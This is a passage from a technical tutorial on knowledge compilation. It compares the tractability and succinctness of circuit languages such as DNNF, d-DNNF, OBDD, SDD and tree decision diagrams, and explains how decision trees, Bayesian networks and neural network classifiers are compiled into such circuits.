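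A variant of this argument separates d-DNNF from DNNF. The negation of any CNF Σ is a DNF of about the same size, and therefore also a DNNF. Suppose ¬Σ had a small d-DNNF. A clause γ follows from Σ exactly when ¬Σ is true on every assignment that makes γ false. We could check this by conditioning the d-DNNF on the negations of γ's literals and testing whether the result is valid, which a d-DNNF allows by counting models. If every DNF had a small d-DNNF, every CNF would therefore again have a small structure with easy clausal entailment.

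None of the results on the 2002 map relies on ETH or SETH, so the refutations of October 2026 leave it unchanged.

### The eight queries

A query returns information about a circuit and leaves the circuit as it was. The map covers eight of them.

| Query | Question | For the admissions classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is the function ever 1? | Does anyone get in? |
| Validity | Is it always 1? | Does everyone get in? |
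| Clausal entailment | Is a given clause true whenever the function is 1? | Has everyone who gets in passed the exam? |
| Implicant | Is the function 1 whenever a given term is true? | Do the exam and work experience guarantee admission? |
| Equivalence | Do two circuits compute the same function? | Do two classifiers always agree? |
| Sentential entailment | Is one function 1 whenever another is? | Does the new classifier admit everyone the old one did? |
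| Model counting | On how many assignments is it 1? | How many kinds of applicant get in? |
| Model enumeration | Which assignments are they? | Which kinds are they? |

Some queries can be answered using others. All the languages on the map allow conditioning in polynomial time, so a fast consistency test also gives fast clausal entailment and enumeration, and a fast validity test gives a fast implicant test. A fast equivalence test gives fast validity and consistency tests, because a circuit is valid if it is equivalent to true and inconsistent if it is equivalent to false.

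The tables below show what was known in 2002. A ✓ means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, ✗ that none can exist, ○ that none exists unless P = NP, and ? that the answer was unknown.

| Language | Consistency | Validity | Clausal entailment | Implicant | Equivalence | Sentential entailment | Counting | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ✓ |
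| d-DNNF | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ○ | ✓ | ✓ |
| FBDD | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ○ | ✓ | ✓ |
| OBDD | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ✓ |
| OBDD, one fixed order | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DNF | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ✓ |
| CNF | ○ | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| MODS | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

DNF has the same row as DNNF, which is strictly more succinct, so queries alone give no reason to prefer DNF. FBDD likewise has the same row as d-DNNF but is less succinct. The two OBDD rows differ only in sentential entailment, which is hard when the two OBDDs have different variable orders. This is because f entails ¬g exactly when f and g share no satisfying assignment, and testing whether two OBDDs with different orders share one is NP-complete.

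### The eight transformations

A transformation returns a new circuit in the same language. Besides conditioning and negation, the map includes conjunction and disjunction, each in two versions. The bounded version combines two circuits, and the unbounded version combines any number of them. Combining two circuits may multiply their sizes, so each step is polynomial but a long series of steps may not be.

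The two remaining transformations are forgetting a set of variables and forgetting a single one. Forgetting X in a function f gives the function that is 1 if f is 1 for at least one value of X:

∃X f = (f with X = 1) ∨ (f with X = 0)

Forgetting grades and work experience in the admissions rule leaves E, meaning that someone who passed the exam could be admitted with suitable values for the other two. In a DNNF, we can forget any set of variables in one pass by replacing each of their literals, negated or not, with true. As with the satisfiability test, decomposability makes this correct, since it rules out and-gates such as X ∧ ¬X.

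| Language | Conditioning | Forgetting | Forgetting one | Conjunction | Bounded conjunction | Disjunction | Bounded disjunction | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ○ | ○ | ✓ | ✓ | ○ |
| d-DNNF | ✓ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ? |
| FBDD | ✓ | ✗ | ○ | ✗ | ○ | ✗ | ○ | ✓ |
| OBDD | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ○ | ✗ | ○ | ✓ |
| OBDD, one fixed order | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
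| DNF | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| CNF | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| MODS | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Most of the conjunction column follows from the fact that every clause has a small circuit in each of these languages except MODS. Any CNF could therefore be compiled quickly into a language with fast unbounded conjunction, and if that language also had a fast consistency test, P would equal NP. FBDDs and OBDDs lack fast unbounded conjunction even if P equals NP, because some CNFs have no small FBDD.

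d-DNNF loses the easy forgetting of DNNF because replacing literals with true can destroy determinism. In (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β), the literals X and ¬X are what keep the two inputs apart, and forgetting X leaves α ∨ β. Forgetting one variable is thus at least as hard as disjoining two circuits. If a polynomial-time algorithm could turn α ∨ β back into a d-DNNF, it would provide a fast validity test for the disjunction of two OBDDs with different orders, and that test is coNP-hard.

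Negating a decision diagram only requires swapping its two leaves, but the same operation on a MODS representation over n variables can turn a list of one model into a list of 2ⁿ − 1.

### Choosing a language

Darwiche and Marquis's rule for using the map is to list the queries and transformations that the application needs, then choose the most succinct language that supports all of them in polynomial time. Clausal entailment is enough to certify that some characteristics guarantee a rejection, and DNNF supports it. Certifying admissions as well requires the implicant test, which calls for d-DNNF. Combining classifiers with "and" and "or" requires bounded conjunction and disjunction. Among the languages in the tables that support both clausal entailment and the implicant test, only OBDDs with a common order also support these two transformations.

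There may be no single most succinct choice. CNF and d-DNNF both qualify if only the implicant test is needed, but parity has a small d-DNNF and no small CNF, while other functions have a small CNF and no small d-DNNF. The rule also doesn't account for compilation time, though in practice more succinct forms tend to compile faster. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compiled logical formulas that contain statements from other theories, such as arithmetic. Substantially more of them compiled into d-DNNF than into OBDDs or SDDs, and they compiled faster. Clausal entailment queries were efficient on all three compiled forms.

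### CNFs without small DNNFs

The 2002 map left open whether DNNF is at least as succinct as PI, the language of prime implicates. Its entry for CNF was conditional, and *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) replaced it with an unconditional one. The paper gives CNFs with n variables for which every equivalent DNNF has size at least 2^{cn}, for some constant c > 0. The best earlier lower bound on DNNF size for any function grew only like 2^{√n}.

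The formulas come from graphs. Each vertex is a variable, and each edge between x and y becomes the clause x ∨ y, so a satisfying assignment picks a set of vertices that touches every edge. The graphs are expanders, meaning that each vertex has at most d neighbours, for a fixed d, but any set of up to half the vertices has many neighbours outside it. The formulas are short, with at most dn/2 clauses for n variables.

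The proof uses the fact that changing an input from 0 to 1 never makes such a formula false. For functions of this kind, replacing every negated variable in a DNNF with true does not change the function. Given a satisfying assignment, one can find a part of the circuit that makes the output 1 by keeping all the inputs of each and-gate and one true input of each or-gate. Because of decomposability, this part is a tree that uses no variable twice. Some gate in the tree has a moderate share of the variables below it. Since the graph is an expander, many edges with no vertex in common join a variable below this gate to one that is not below it.

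Let x and y be the two ends of such an edge, with x below the gate. Then either all the traced trees through the gate contain x, or all of them contain y. Otherwise we could take the lower part of a tree without x and the upper part of a tree without y and join them at the gate. The joined tree would make the output 1 with both x and y set to 0, which violates the clause x ∨ y. So all the assignments that pass through one gate set the same large set of variables to 1. Only an exponentially small fraction of the satisfying assignments set all of those variables to 1, so the circuit needs exponentially many gates.

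The same formulas also show that DNNF is not at least as succinct as PI. They contain no negation and no clause that includes another, so they already list all their prime implicates. It follows that d-DNNF is not at least as succinct as PI either, which was a separate open question.

DNNF is also no longer the most succinct language with its set of operations. *A Compiler for Weak Decomposable Negation Normal Form*, by Illner and Kučera, studies circuits in which two inputs of an and-gate may share a variable, roughly, if it has the same sign in both. These circuits allow the same queries and transformations as DNNFs and are strictly more succinct. The expander formulas are an example of the difference, since they are CNFs without negations and so already meet the weaker condition.

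### SDDs and the price of a variable tree

SDDs and structured d-DNNFs, whose and-gates all follow one variable tree, came after the 2002 map. SDDs include OBDDs as a special case and can be exponentially smaller. Bova proved this in 2016 with the hidden weighted bit function, which outputs the value of the k-th input when k inputs are 1. With n inputs, this function has SDDs of size at most cubic in n but no polynomial-size OBDD. *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (2015) gives functions whose SDDs are exponentially larger than their FBDDs, and therefore than their decision-DNNFs.

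*A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes a table comparing the transformations of these languages when all circuits involved share one variable tree or order. The table's negative entries hold without any assumption. None of the languages allows fast unbounded conjunction or disjunction, or fast forgetting of many variables, so the table omits them.

| Language | Conditioning | Forgetting one | Bounded conjunction | Bounded disjunction | Negation |
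|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBDD | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| SDD | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Canonical SDD | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Structured d-DNNF | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

A form is canonical if each function has exactly one circuit of that form for a given tree. This makes equivalent circuits trivial to recognise, which helps compilers avoid repeated work. A function's canonical OBDD is also its smallest, but its canonical SDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest equivalent SDD. Conjoining two canonical SDDs can also give a function whose canonical SDD is exponentially larger than either.

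The last row of the table rests on a result by Vinall-Smeeth (2024), in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*. For every n there is a function that has a structured d-DNNF of size n, while every structured DNNF for its negation, deterministic or not, has size at least

$$n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$$

where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors. Growth of this kind is called quasipolynomial: faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. For n = 1,024, and ignoring constants, n^{log n} is 2¹⁰⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

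The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how much two people must tell each other to compute a function when each sees only part of the input. Take a balanced split of the variables, meaning one into two groups of comparable size. A rectangle is a set of assignments that combines every member of some set of left halves with every member of some set of right halves. If a function has a structured DNNF of size s, then for some balanced split at most s rectangles cover exactly its satisfying assignments, and if the circuit is deterministic the rectangles don't overlap. Vinall-Smeeth starts from a known function g that has a DNF with about 2^k terms, no two of which are ever true together. For one particular split, it takes about 2^{k²} rectangles to cover exactly the assignments on which g is 0. He then builds a larger function from g for which this lower bound holds under every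 balanced split. The larger function has a structured d-DNNF of size n, where n is about 2^k, but any structured DNNF for its negation has size at least about 2^{k²}, which is n^{log n}.

The theorem also implies that structured d-DNNF is strictly more succinct than SDD, which had been an open question since 2015. Negating an SDD takes polynomial time, so a small SDD for Vinall-Smeeth's function would give a small SDD for its negation. That SDD would also be a small structured DNNF, which the theorem rules out.

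### Tree decision diagrams

SDDs can be much smaller than OBDDs, but they lack the OBDD's small canonical form. Capelli and colleagues introduced tree decision diagrams (TDDs) to keep that form while using a variable tree. At each node of the tree, a TDD sorts the possible assignments to the variables below it into groups. Each group at a parent node is a list of pairs that combine one group from the left branch with one from the right, and no pair may belong to two groups. This condition is easy to check by reading the lists, unlike determinism in a general d-DNNF.

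For the admissions rule and the tree ((E, F), (G, W)), the left branch has two groups of applicants who may still get in: repeat applicants who passed the exam and first-time applicants who passed it. The right branch has one group with good grades or work experience and one with neither. The output lists three of the four pairs of groups, leaving out first-time applicants with neither good grades nor work experience.

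A function has a unique smallest TDD for a given tree, which can be computed in polynomial time from any other TDD for the same function and tree. In this smallest TDD, the number of groups at a tree node equals the number of different functions, other than the constant 0, that can remain after fixing the variables below that node. TDDs allow the same transformations as OBDDs with a fixed order. An OBDD is in effect a TDD whose tree has a single variable attached to each branching point.

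TDDs can be smaller than OBDDs for CNFs of small treewidth. Treewidth measures how far the connections between variables are from forming a tree. A CNF with n variables, m clauses and treewidth k has a TDD with at most 2^k groups at each tree node. Conjoining the clauses one at a time and minimising after each step builds this TDD in time 2^{O(k)}·mn. Razgon found CNFs of treewidth O(log n) whose OBDDs all have size at least n^{c log n} for some constant c, and these CNFs have polynomial-size TDDs. However, TDDs need exponential size for the hidden weighted bit function. Every TDD has an equivalent SDD whose size is at most quadratic in the size of the TDD, though on a different tree.

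It remained open whether some functions have TDDs exponentially smaller than their OBDDs. In September 2026 Berkholz, Micun and colleagues (2026), in *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*, proved that none do. Their method turns the two branches of a tree node into diagrams and stacks them, with one copy of the lower diagram for each group at the end of the upper one. The branch with more variables goes on top, so the copies are always of the smaller branch. If M(k) is the size needed for k variables and w the largest number of groups at any tree node, then

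M(k) ≤ M(k − 1) + w · M(⌊k/2⌋)

A diagram of half the size can contain copies of one a quarter of the size, and so on, but only about log n times. The resulting OBDD has size at most on the order of (√n · w)^{log n + 2}, which is quasipolynomial. Razgon's formulas therefore give essentially the largest possible gap.

The languages with variable trees now line up like this:

| More succinct | Less succinct | Known gap |
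|---|---|---|
| TDD | OBDD | quasipolynomial, and never larger |
| SDD | TDD | exponential |
| Structured d-DNNF | SDD | at least quasipolynomial |
| d-DNNF | structured d-DNNF | exponential |

Decision-DNNFs were not on the 2002 map either. Any decision-DNNF likewise has an equivalent FBDD of at most quasipolynomial size.

### Counting dimensions instead of functions

TDDs need so much space for the hidden weighted bit function because they keep a separate group for each function that can remain after some variables are fixed, even when these functions are closely related. *Factor Rank* (de Colnet and Szeider, November 2026) exploits such relations. In its example, x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ (x₂ ∧ x₄), where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", fixing x₁ and x₂ can leave four different functions of x₃ and x₄, namely x₃, x₃ ⊕ x₄, the negation of x₃, and the negation of x₃ ⊕ x₄. A TDD with x₁ and x₂ in one branch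 has four groups there. Since the negation of a function g is 1 − g, the fourth function equals the first minus the second plus the third, so storing three is enough.

Algebraic TDDs store, at each tree node, the smallest number of functions that can produce all the others by adding and subtracting multiples. This number is the rank of a matrix, and the factor rank is its maximum over the tree. Algebraic TDDs are also canonical, with exactly one for each function and tree. Counting, conditioning, negation, conjunction or disjunction of two diagrams, and forgetting one variable all take polynomial time. For the hidden weighted bit function, the factor rank is at most n + 2 on every tree, so the algebraic TDD has polynomial size.

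Algebraic TDDs are not NNF circuits, since they add and multiply rational numbers, including negative ones. This also makes negation easy, because subtracting a function from 1 negates it and raises each rank by at most one. Any structured d-DNNF with s gates has factor rank at most s on its own tree. The negation of Vinall-Smeeth's function therefore has a small algebraic TDD, although it has no small structured d-DNNF. De Colnet and Szeider checked their core results in the proof assistant Lean.

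### Negation and equivalence for d-DNNF

For d-DNNFs without a variable tree, it is still open whether negation takes polynomial time. And-gates are not the obstacle. We can write the negation of α ∧ β as

¬α ∨ (α ∧ ¬β)

which is deterministic, and decomposable if α and β share no variables. The negation of an or-gate α ∨ β is ¬α ∧ ¬β, and here the two inputs usually do share variables. A decision gate avoids this, because the negation of (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β) is (X ∧ ¬α) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬β). If we apply these two rules to a decision-DNNF and keep each subcircuit next to its negation, we get a d-DNNF for the negated function of linear size. The open question therefore only concerns circuits with other kinds of or-gate.

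Vinall-Smeeth's theorem doesn't settle whether general d-DNNFs are easy to negate. His lower bound relies on all and-gates following one tree. A general d-DNNF can divide its variables differently in different places, so it might still represent his negated function compactly. If negation were easy, the negations of expander formulas would have no small d-DNNFs, because negating such a d-DNNF would give a small one for the expander formula, and none exists. These negations are DNFs with one two-literal term per edge.

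The other question mark for d-DNNF in the 2002 tables, equivalence, is also still open, in that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that always gives the right answer. But Darwiche and Marquis already noted a randomised test, which gives each variable X a random whole number r from a range of N values, gives ¬X the value 1 − r, and evaluates both circuits with AND as multiplication and OR as addition. Each d-DNNF then computes the value of a polynomial that is linear in every variable and agrees with the function on all 0–1 inputs, and every function has only one such polynomial. Equivalent circuits therefore always give equal results, and inequivalent circuits with n variables do so with probability at most n/N. With 60 features and N = 6,000, one run misses a difference with probability at most 1 in 100, and five independent runs all miss it with probability at most 1 in 10 billion,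 which is reliable enough for comparing two versions of a classifier.

For structured circuits, a polynomial-time equivalence test without randomness was long known only when both circuits follow the same tree. Berkholz and colleagues found one for TDDs on different trees and noted that the question was open for SDDs and structured d-DNNFs. The work of de Colnet and Szeider appears to answer it, because it shows how to move an algebraic TDD from one tree to another in time polynomial in the sizes of the old and new diagrams. To compare two structured d-DNNFs, one could turn both into algebraic TDDs and rebuild the first on the second one's tree. If the functions are equal, the rebuilt diagram must be identical to the second, so one can answer "different" as soon as the rebuilding exceeds the time bound for a diagram of that size.

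### Easy counting without a small circuit

*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that, unless every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm, some functions on which counting is easy have no small circuit in any language of this kind. The proof starts from the fact that the known circuits allow more than counting.

Give every positive literal in a smooth d-DNNF the value t and every negated one the value 1. The output is then a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of t^k is the number of satisfying assignments with exactly k ones. For the admissions rule this gives

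t + 2t² + 3t³ + t⁴

so two kinds of applicant get in with exactly two features true: those who passed the exam, have applied before, and have either good grades or work experience, but not both. The coefficients add up to 7, as they should.

Broadrick and colleagues constructed functions for which one can count the satisfying assignments in polynomial time, with any of the inputs fixed, but cannot count in polynomial time those with a given number of ones. No polynomial-time procedure can produce d-DNNFs for these functions, or any of the more general arithmetic circuits they consider, because one could use such circuits to count the assignments with a given number of ones in polynomial time.

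## Turning a trained classifier into a tractable circuit

The map describes what one can do with a circuit, but training produces a decision tree, a table of probabilities or a matrix of weights. To use the map's queries, one must first build a circuit that gives the same output as the model on every instance. The effort this takes depends on the model. A decision tree is almost a circuit already, a single neuron with small integer weights compiles quickly, and a network of a few hundred neurons may be infeasible to compile.

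A classifier with more than two classes needs one formula for each class, true on exactly the instances in that class. Darwiche calls these class formulas. With two classes, one formula is enough because the other is its negation.

### Decision trees and numeric features

We convert a decision tree to a decision-DNNF as we did the admissions diagram, by replacing each test with a decision gate. The circuit is about as large as the tree. If a path tests a feature twice, we drop the second test because the first already determines its answer.

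Darwiche also describes a conversion that replaces a node testing X with

(¬X ∨ α) ∧ (X ∨ β)

where α is whatever follows if X is 1 and β whatever follows if it is 0. This is true in the same cases as the decision gate. For the admissions diagram it gives, after we remove the constants,

E ∧ (¬E ∨ ¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

A circuit is or-decomposable if the inputs of each or-gate share no variables. Negating a DNNF circuit turns its and-gates into or-gates, so the or-decomposable circuits are exactly the negations of DNNF circuits. Some explanations take only linear time to compute on or-decomposable circuits, so this form is a useful target for a classifier compiler.

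Numeric features are easy to handle in a decision tree because the tree divides each one into a few ranges. One of Darwiche's examples uses three ranges of age and four of body mass index (BMI), so every patient falls into one of twelve groups. The tree's output is yes for a BMI of at least 30 in patients under 18, at least 27 in those from 18 up to 40, and at least 25 in older patients. The circuit over these ranges computes exactly the same function as the tree. A random forest, which combines many trees, may use many more cut-off points, and Darwiche mentions forests in which a single feature has thousands of ranges.

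If we represent the ranges with Boolean variables, some combinations make no sense. The variables "age ≥ 18" and "age ≥ 40" have four combinations of values, and one of them describes a patient who is over 40 and under 18. A compiler that ignores this will count impossible patients. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* solves the problem by adding clauses such as

¬(age ≥ 40) ∨ (age ≥ 18)

before compilation, which rule out every impossible combination. An ordinary d-DNNF compiler can then do the rest. The method also covers conditions on several numbers at once, such as x − y ≤ 3.

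Neural networks are harder because they compare weighted sums of all their inputs with a threshold, so no single feature has fixed cut-off points. One has to round the inputs to get a finite set of instances, and the circuit then describes the classifier with rounded inputs.

### Bayesian network classifiers

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables together with the probability of each variable given its parents. Used as a classifier, it computes the probability of each class given the features. Although this calculation uses probabilities rather than logical operations, Chan and Darwiche showed in 2003 how to compile the simplest kind, naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class.

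The pregnancy classifier from Darwiche's tutorial shows how this works. It starts from a probability of 0.87 and answers yes if the three test results U, B and S bring the probability to at least 0.90. It is easier to follow in odds. A probability of 0.87 means odds of about 6.7 to 1, and the threshold is 9 to 1. Each result multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
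|---|---|---|
| U | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| S | 90 | 0.10 |

Suppose the compiler reads U, then B, then S. If U is positive and B negative, the odds become about 18. If U is negative and B positive, they become about 12. In both cases, a positive S takes the odds far above 9 and a negative S takes them below it, so the two branches make the same decisions from here on and can share one node that tests S.

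The compiler does not have to try all the remaining results to see this. When it compiles the first branch, it works out the range of odds for which the decisions on the remaining tests stay the same. With only S left, this equivalence interval runs from 0.1 to about 90. The second branch arrives with odds of 12, which is inside the interval, so the compiler reuses the node. The branch with two negative results has odds of 0.8 and reuses it too. With two positive results the answer is yes even if S is negative. The whole classifier is therefore

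S ∨ (U ∧ B)

and its decision graph has three tests, where a full tree would have seven. The same reasoning gives an equivalence interval for the classifier as a whole. Any starting probability between 0.684 and 0.970 leads to the same eight decisions. Below that range, a patient with positive U and B and negative S would get a no, and above it a patient with only U positive would get a yes.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche extended the method to tree-shaped networks in 2018 and to networks of any shape in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (2019). The 2019 algorithm produces ordered decision graphs, with guarantees on compilation time and size. In a general network, features can influence one another through hidden variables, so a single number no longer summarises the features the compiler has processed. The algorithm therefore puts the features into a sequence of blocks.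 For each pair of neighbouring blocks, one network variable must carry all the influence of the class and the earlier features on the later ones. If a network has few such variables, the blocks are large and the algorithm must try many combinations of feature values in each.

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, replace the sequence with a tree and allow several variables to carry the influence between its parts. The main saving comes from deciding cases early. Suppose a single variable H, with two values, links the features read so far to the others, and the probabilities so far are these:

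| | Class "yes" | Class "no" |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| H = 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The unread features can only multiply each row by a number that is the same for both classes, and the classifier then adds up each column. Since "yes" has the larger entry in both rows, it will have the larger total whatever the other features are, and the compiler can stop. If "yes" had the larger entry in one row and "no" in the other, the compiler would have to read more features.

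The algorithm handles any number of classes. For each one, it builds a decomposable circuit for the instances outside the class, then negates it to get an or-decomposable formula for the class. Each or-gate in the circuit before negation joins cases that give different values to the same features, so that circuit is also deterministic and allows model counting.

Zhang and Darwiche compared the two algorithms on 554 problems from five Bayesian networks, with 13 to 30 features and two classes. Within four hours per problem, the 2019 algorithm finished 166 and the new one 492. They also reran four hard problems from the earlier work, all with 22 features:

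| Class variable | Time, 2019 algorithm | Time, 2026 algorithm | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 s | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 s | 262 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |

Three of the older times are longer than the benchmark's four-hour limit, so they must come from separate runs. This makes the exact ratios somewhat uncertain, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The circuits are also small compared with what they represent. For CNBG, 2,453 nodes describe a class of 1,719,892 instances out of 4,194,304.

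### One threshold neuron

The neurons that compile most easily have a step activation, meaning that they output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Take a neuron with inputs A, B and C, weights 2, 1 and 1, and threshold 3. If A is 0, the sum is at most 2 and the neuron never fires. If A is 1, it needs at least one of the others. So it computes

A ∧ (B ∨ C)

To build its OBDD without guessing the formula, we read the inputs one at a time and keep track of the partial sum. In the order B, C, A, the situation before the last test is:

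| Values of B and C | Partial sum | Sum if A = 0 | Sum if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| both 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Four assignments lead to only three partial sums, because B alone and C alone both give 1. What happens next depends only on the partial sum, so assignments with equal sums can share a node. We can merge further by the same interval argument as for naive Bayes. With sums 1 and 2, the neuron fires exactly if A is 1, and with sum 0 it never fires. The finished diagram has three tests:

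```
test B
├─ 1: test A (shared)
└─ 0: test C
      ├─ 1: test A (shared)
      └─ 0: output 0
```

The shared test of A outputs A's value.

Merging equal sums also bounds the size of the OBDD for any neuron with integer weights. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Every partial sum is a whole number between the sum of the negative weights and the sum of the positive weights, so there are at most W + 1 of them. The OBDD therefore has at most W + 1 nodes for each input, or n(W + 1) for n inputs, while the number of assignments doubles with every input. A neuron with 200 inputs and weights between −10 and 10 has an OBDD of at most about 400,000 nodes.

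Darwiche describes an algorithm of this kind that runs in time O(nW), where W includes the threshold. For real-valued weights, one multiplies them by a constant and drops the decimals. With a constant of 1,000, this changes each weight by less than 0.001 and a sum over 200 inputs by less than 0.2, so only instances within 0.2 of the threshold can change class. Each extra decimal place multiplies the bound on the size by ten. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers but exponential in their number of digits.

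The bound can be very pessimistic. With weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all partial sums are different, but the neuron only compares a binary number with a constant. An OBDD that reads the inputs from largest weight to smallest can do this with one test per input.

### Networks of neurons

A neural network with binary inputs and step activations is a Boolean circuit whose gates are neurons, because every wire carries a 0 or a 1. One way to obtain such a network is to train with a smooth activation function, then replace it with a step function and keep the weights. Choi, Shi and colleagues were among the first to work on compiling such networks, in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (2019).

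A small example has two hidden neurons. One is the neuron above, A ∧ (B ∨ C), and the other fires if B and C are both 1. The output neuron fires if either of them does. The network computes

(A ∧ (B ∨ C)) ∨ (B ∧ C)

which is true exactly when at least two of the three inputs are 1. A single neuron with weights 1, 1, 1 and threshold 2 would do the same, which is hard to see from the weights and easy to check by comparing OBDDs.

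Binarised neural networks restrict all weights and activations to −1 and 1. Each neuron only counts how many inputs agree in sign with their weights. If a of the n inputs agree, the sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n, so the neuron fires exactly when a is at least some threshold k. An OBDD for "at least k of n" has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is 16,512 for 256 inputs and k = 128. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses this structure to turn whole blocks of a binarised network into counting constraints and then into BDDs.

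Combining the neurons takes the most computation. An OBDD for the whole network must keep enough information to determine every hidden neuron's output, and the direct way is to track a partial sum for each. With 64 input variables and five hidden neurons, this allows up to 64⁵ nodes per variable, or about a billion. With eleven hidden neurons, the bound exceeds 2⁶⁴, the number of possible input assignments, and is therefore uninformative. Merging nodes usually keeps the actual diagram well below the bound, but the number of hidden neurons affects its size far more than the number of input variables does.

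Another method learns an OBDD by querying the network, without combining neurons. It follows Dana Angluin's 1987 procedure for learning finite automata. The learner keeps a provisional diagram in which two partial inputs share a node until it finds a shared completion for which the network gives them different outputs. A satisfiability solver then checks whether the diagram and the network agree on every input in the region under study. If they don't, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the learner uses it to split a node. Each round adds at least one node, so a small final diagram takes few rounds. But each round includes a satisfiability problem about the whole network, which may be hard.

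Other compilers produce less restricted circuits. Bertossi and León, in *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, turn a binary neural network into a d-DNNF circuit. They found that computing Shap scores on the circuit was much faster than by running the network.

In 2020, Darwiche and three colleagues applied the O(nW) method to networks that classify handwritten digits, and it worked on networks with hundreds of inputs. Two networks trained on the same digits were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness, the number of pixels that must change to alter the network's decision.

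Two classifiers with the same test accuracy can differ in robustness. Suppose two networks are trained to tell black squares from white ones, each with five pixels, on data containing only completely black and completely white images. One network learns to look at the first pixel, and the other learns to take a majority vote. Both classify every image in the data correctly. But changing the first pixel always changes the first network's answer, while the second network still classifies a clean image correctly with two wrong pixels. Averaged over all 32 possible images, the number of pixel changes needed to change the answer is 1 for the first network and 46/32, or about 1.4, for the second. Testing accuracy on clean images would not reveal this difference. A compiled circuit makes it possible to measure robustness over all possible inputs, including those missing from the data.

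### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest lets its trees vote. With three trees T₁, T₂ and T₃, the forest answers yes exactly if

(T₁ ∧ T₂) ∨ (T₁ ∧ T₃) ∨ (T₂ ∧ T₃)

Darwiche points out that feeding the trees' circuits into a majority circuit is an easy way to build a circuit for the whole forest. Because different trees test the same features, the result need not be or-decomposable, even if each tree's circuit is, and it is usually not decomposable either. In boosted trees, each tree outputs a number and the model compares the sum with a threshold. This resembles a neuron whose inputs are the leaves that an instance reaches, and the shared features cause the same problem.

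The expander formulas from the previous section show that this can be impossible to repair. Such a formula joins m clauses of the form x ∨ y with "and", and every equivalent DNNF is exponentially large. A forest of small trees can compute it. Each clause gets a tree that tests x and, if necessary, y, and another m − 1 trees always answer no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m votes, so the forest answers yes exactly when all the clause trees do. A network with one hidden layer can do the same, with one hidden neuron per clause and an output neuron that fires only if all m hidden neurons do. So for some forests of tiny trees, and some networks with a single hidden layer, no compiler can produce a small circuit in DNNF or in any language inside it.

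These examples are artificial, and a forest trained on real data might be much easier to compile. The usual way to find out is to write the forest as a CNF and give it to a general-purpose compiler.

### Compiling from CNF

Any circuit can be written as a CNF of about the same size if we add a new variable for each gate. For an and-gate with inputs A and B, we introduce a variable z and the clauses

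(¬z ∨ A) ∧ (¬z ∨ B) ∧ (z ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬B)

which force z to equal A ∧ B. One more clause demands that the output be true. Each instance fixes the values of all the new variables, so the CNF has exactly as many satisfying assignments as the classifier has positive instances.

General compilers turn a CNF into a decision-DNNF recursively. *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* gives the basic procedure. If some clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true, so the compiler fixes it. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it compiles each group separately and joins the results with a decomposable and-gate. Otherwise it picks a variable, compiles the formula once with the variable true and once with it false, and joins the two results with a decision gate. It also stores the circuit for each formula it compiles, so it never compiles the same one twice.

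Lagniez and Lonca (2026), in *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing*, use this formula as an example:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ c ∨ d)

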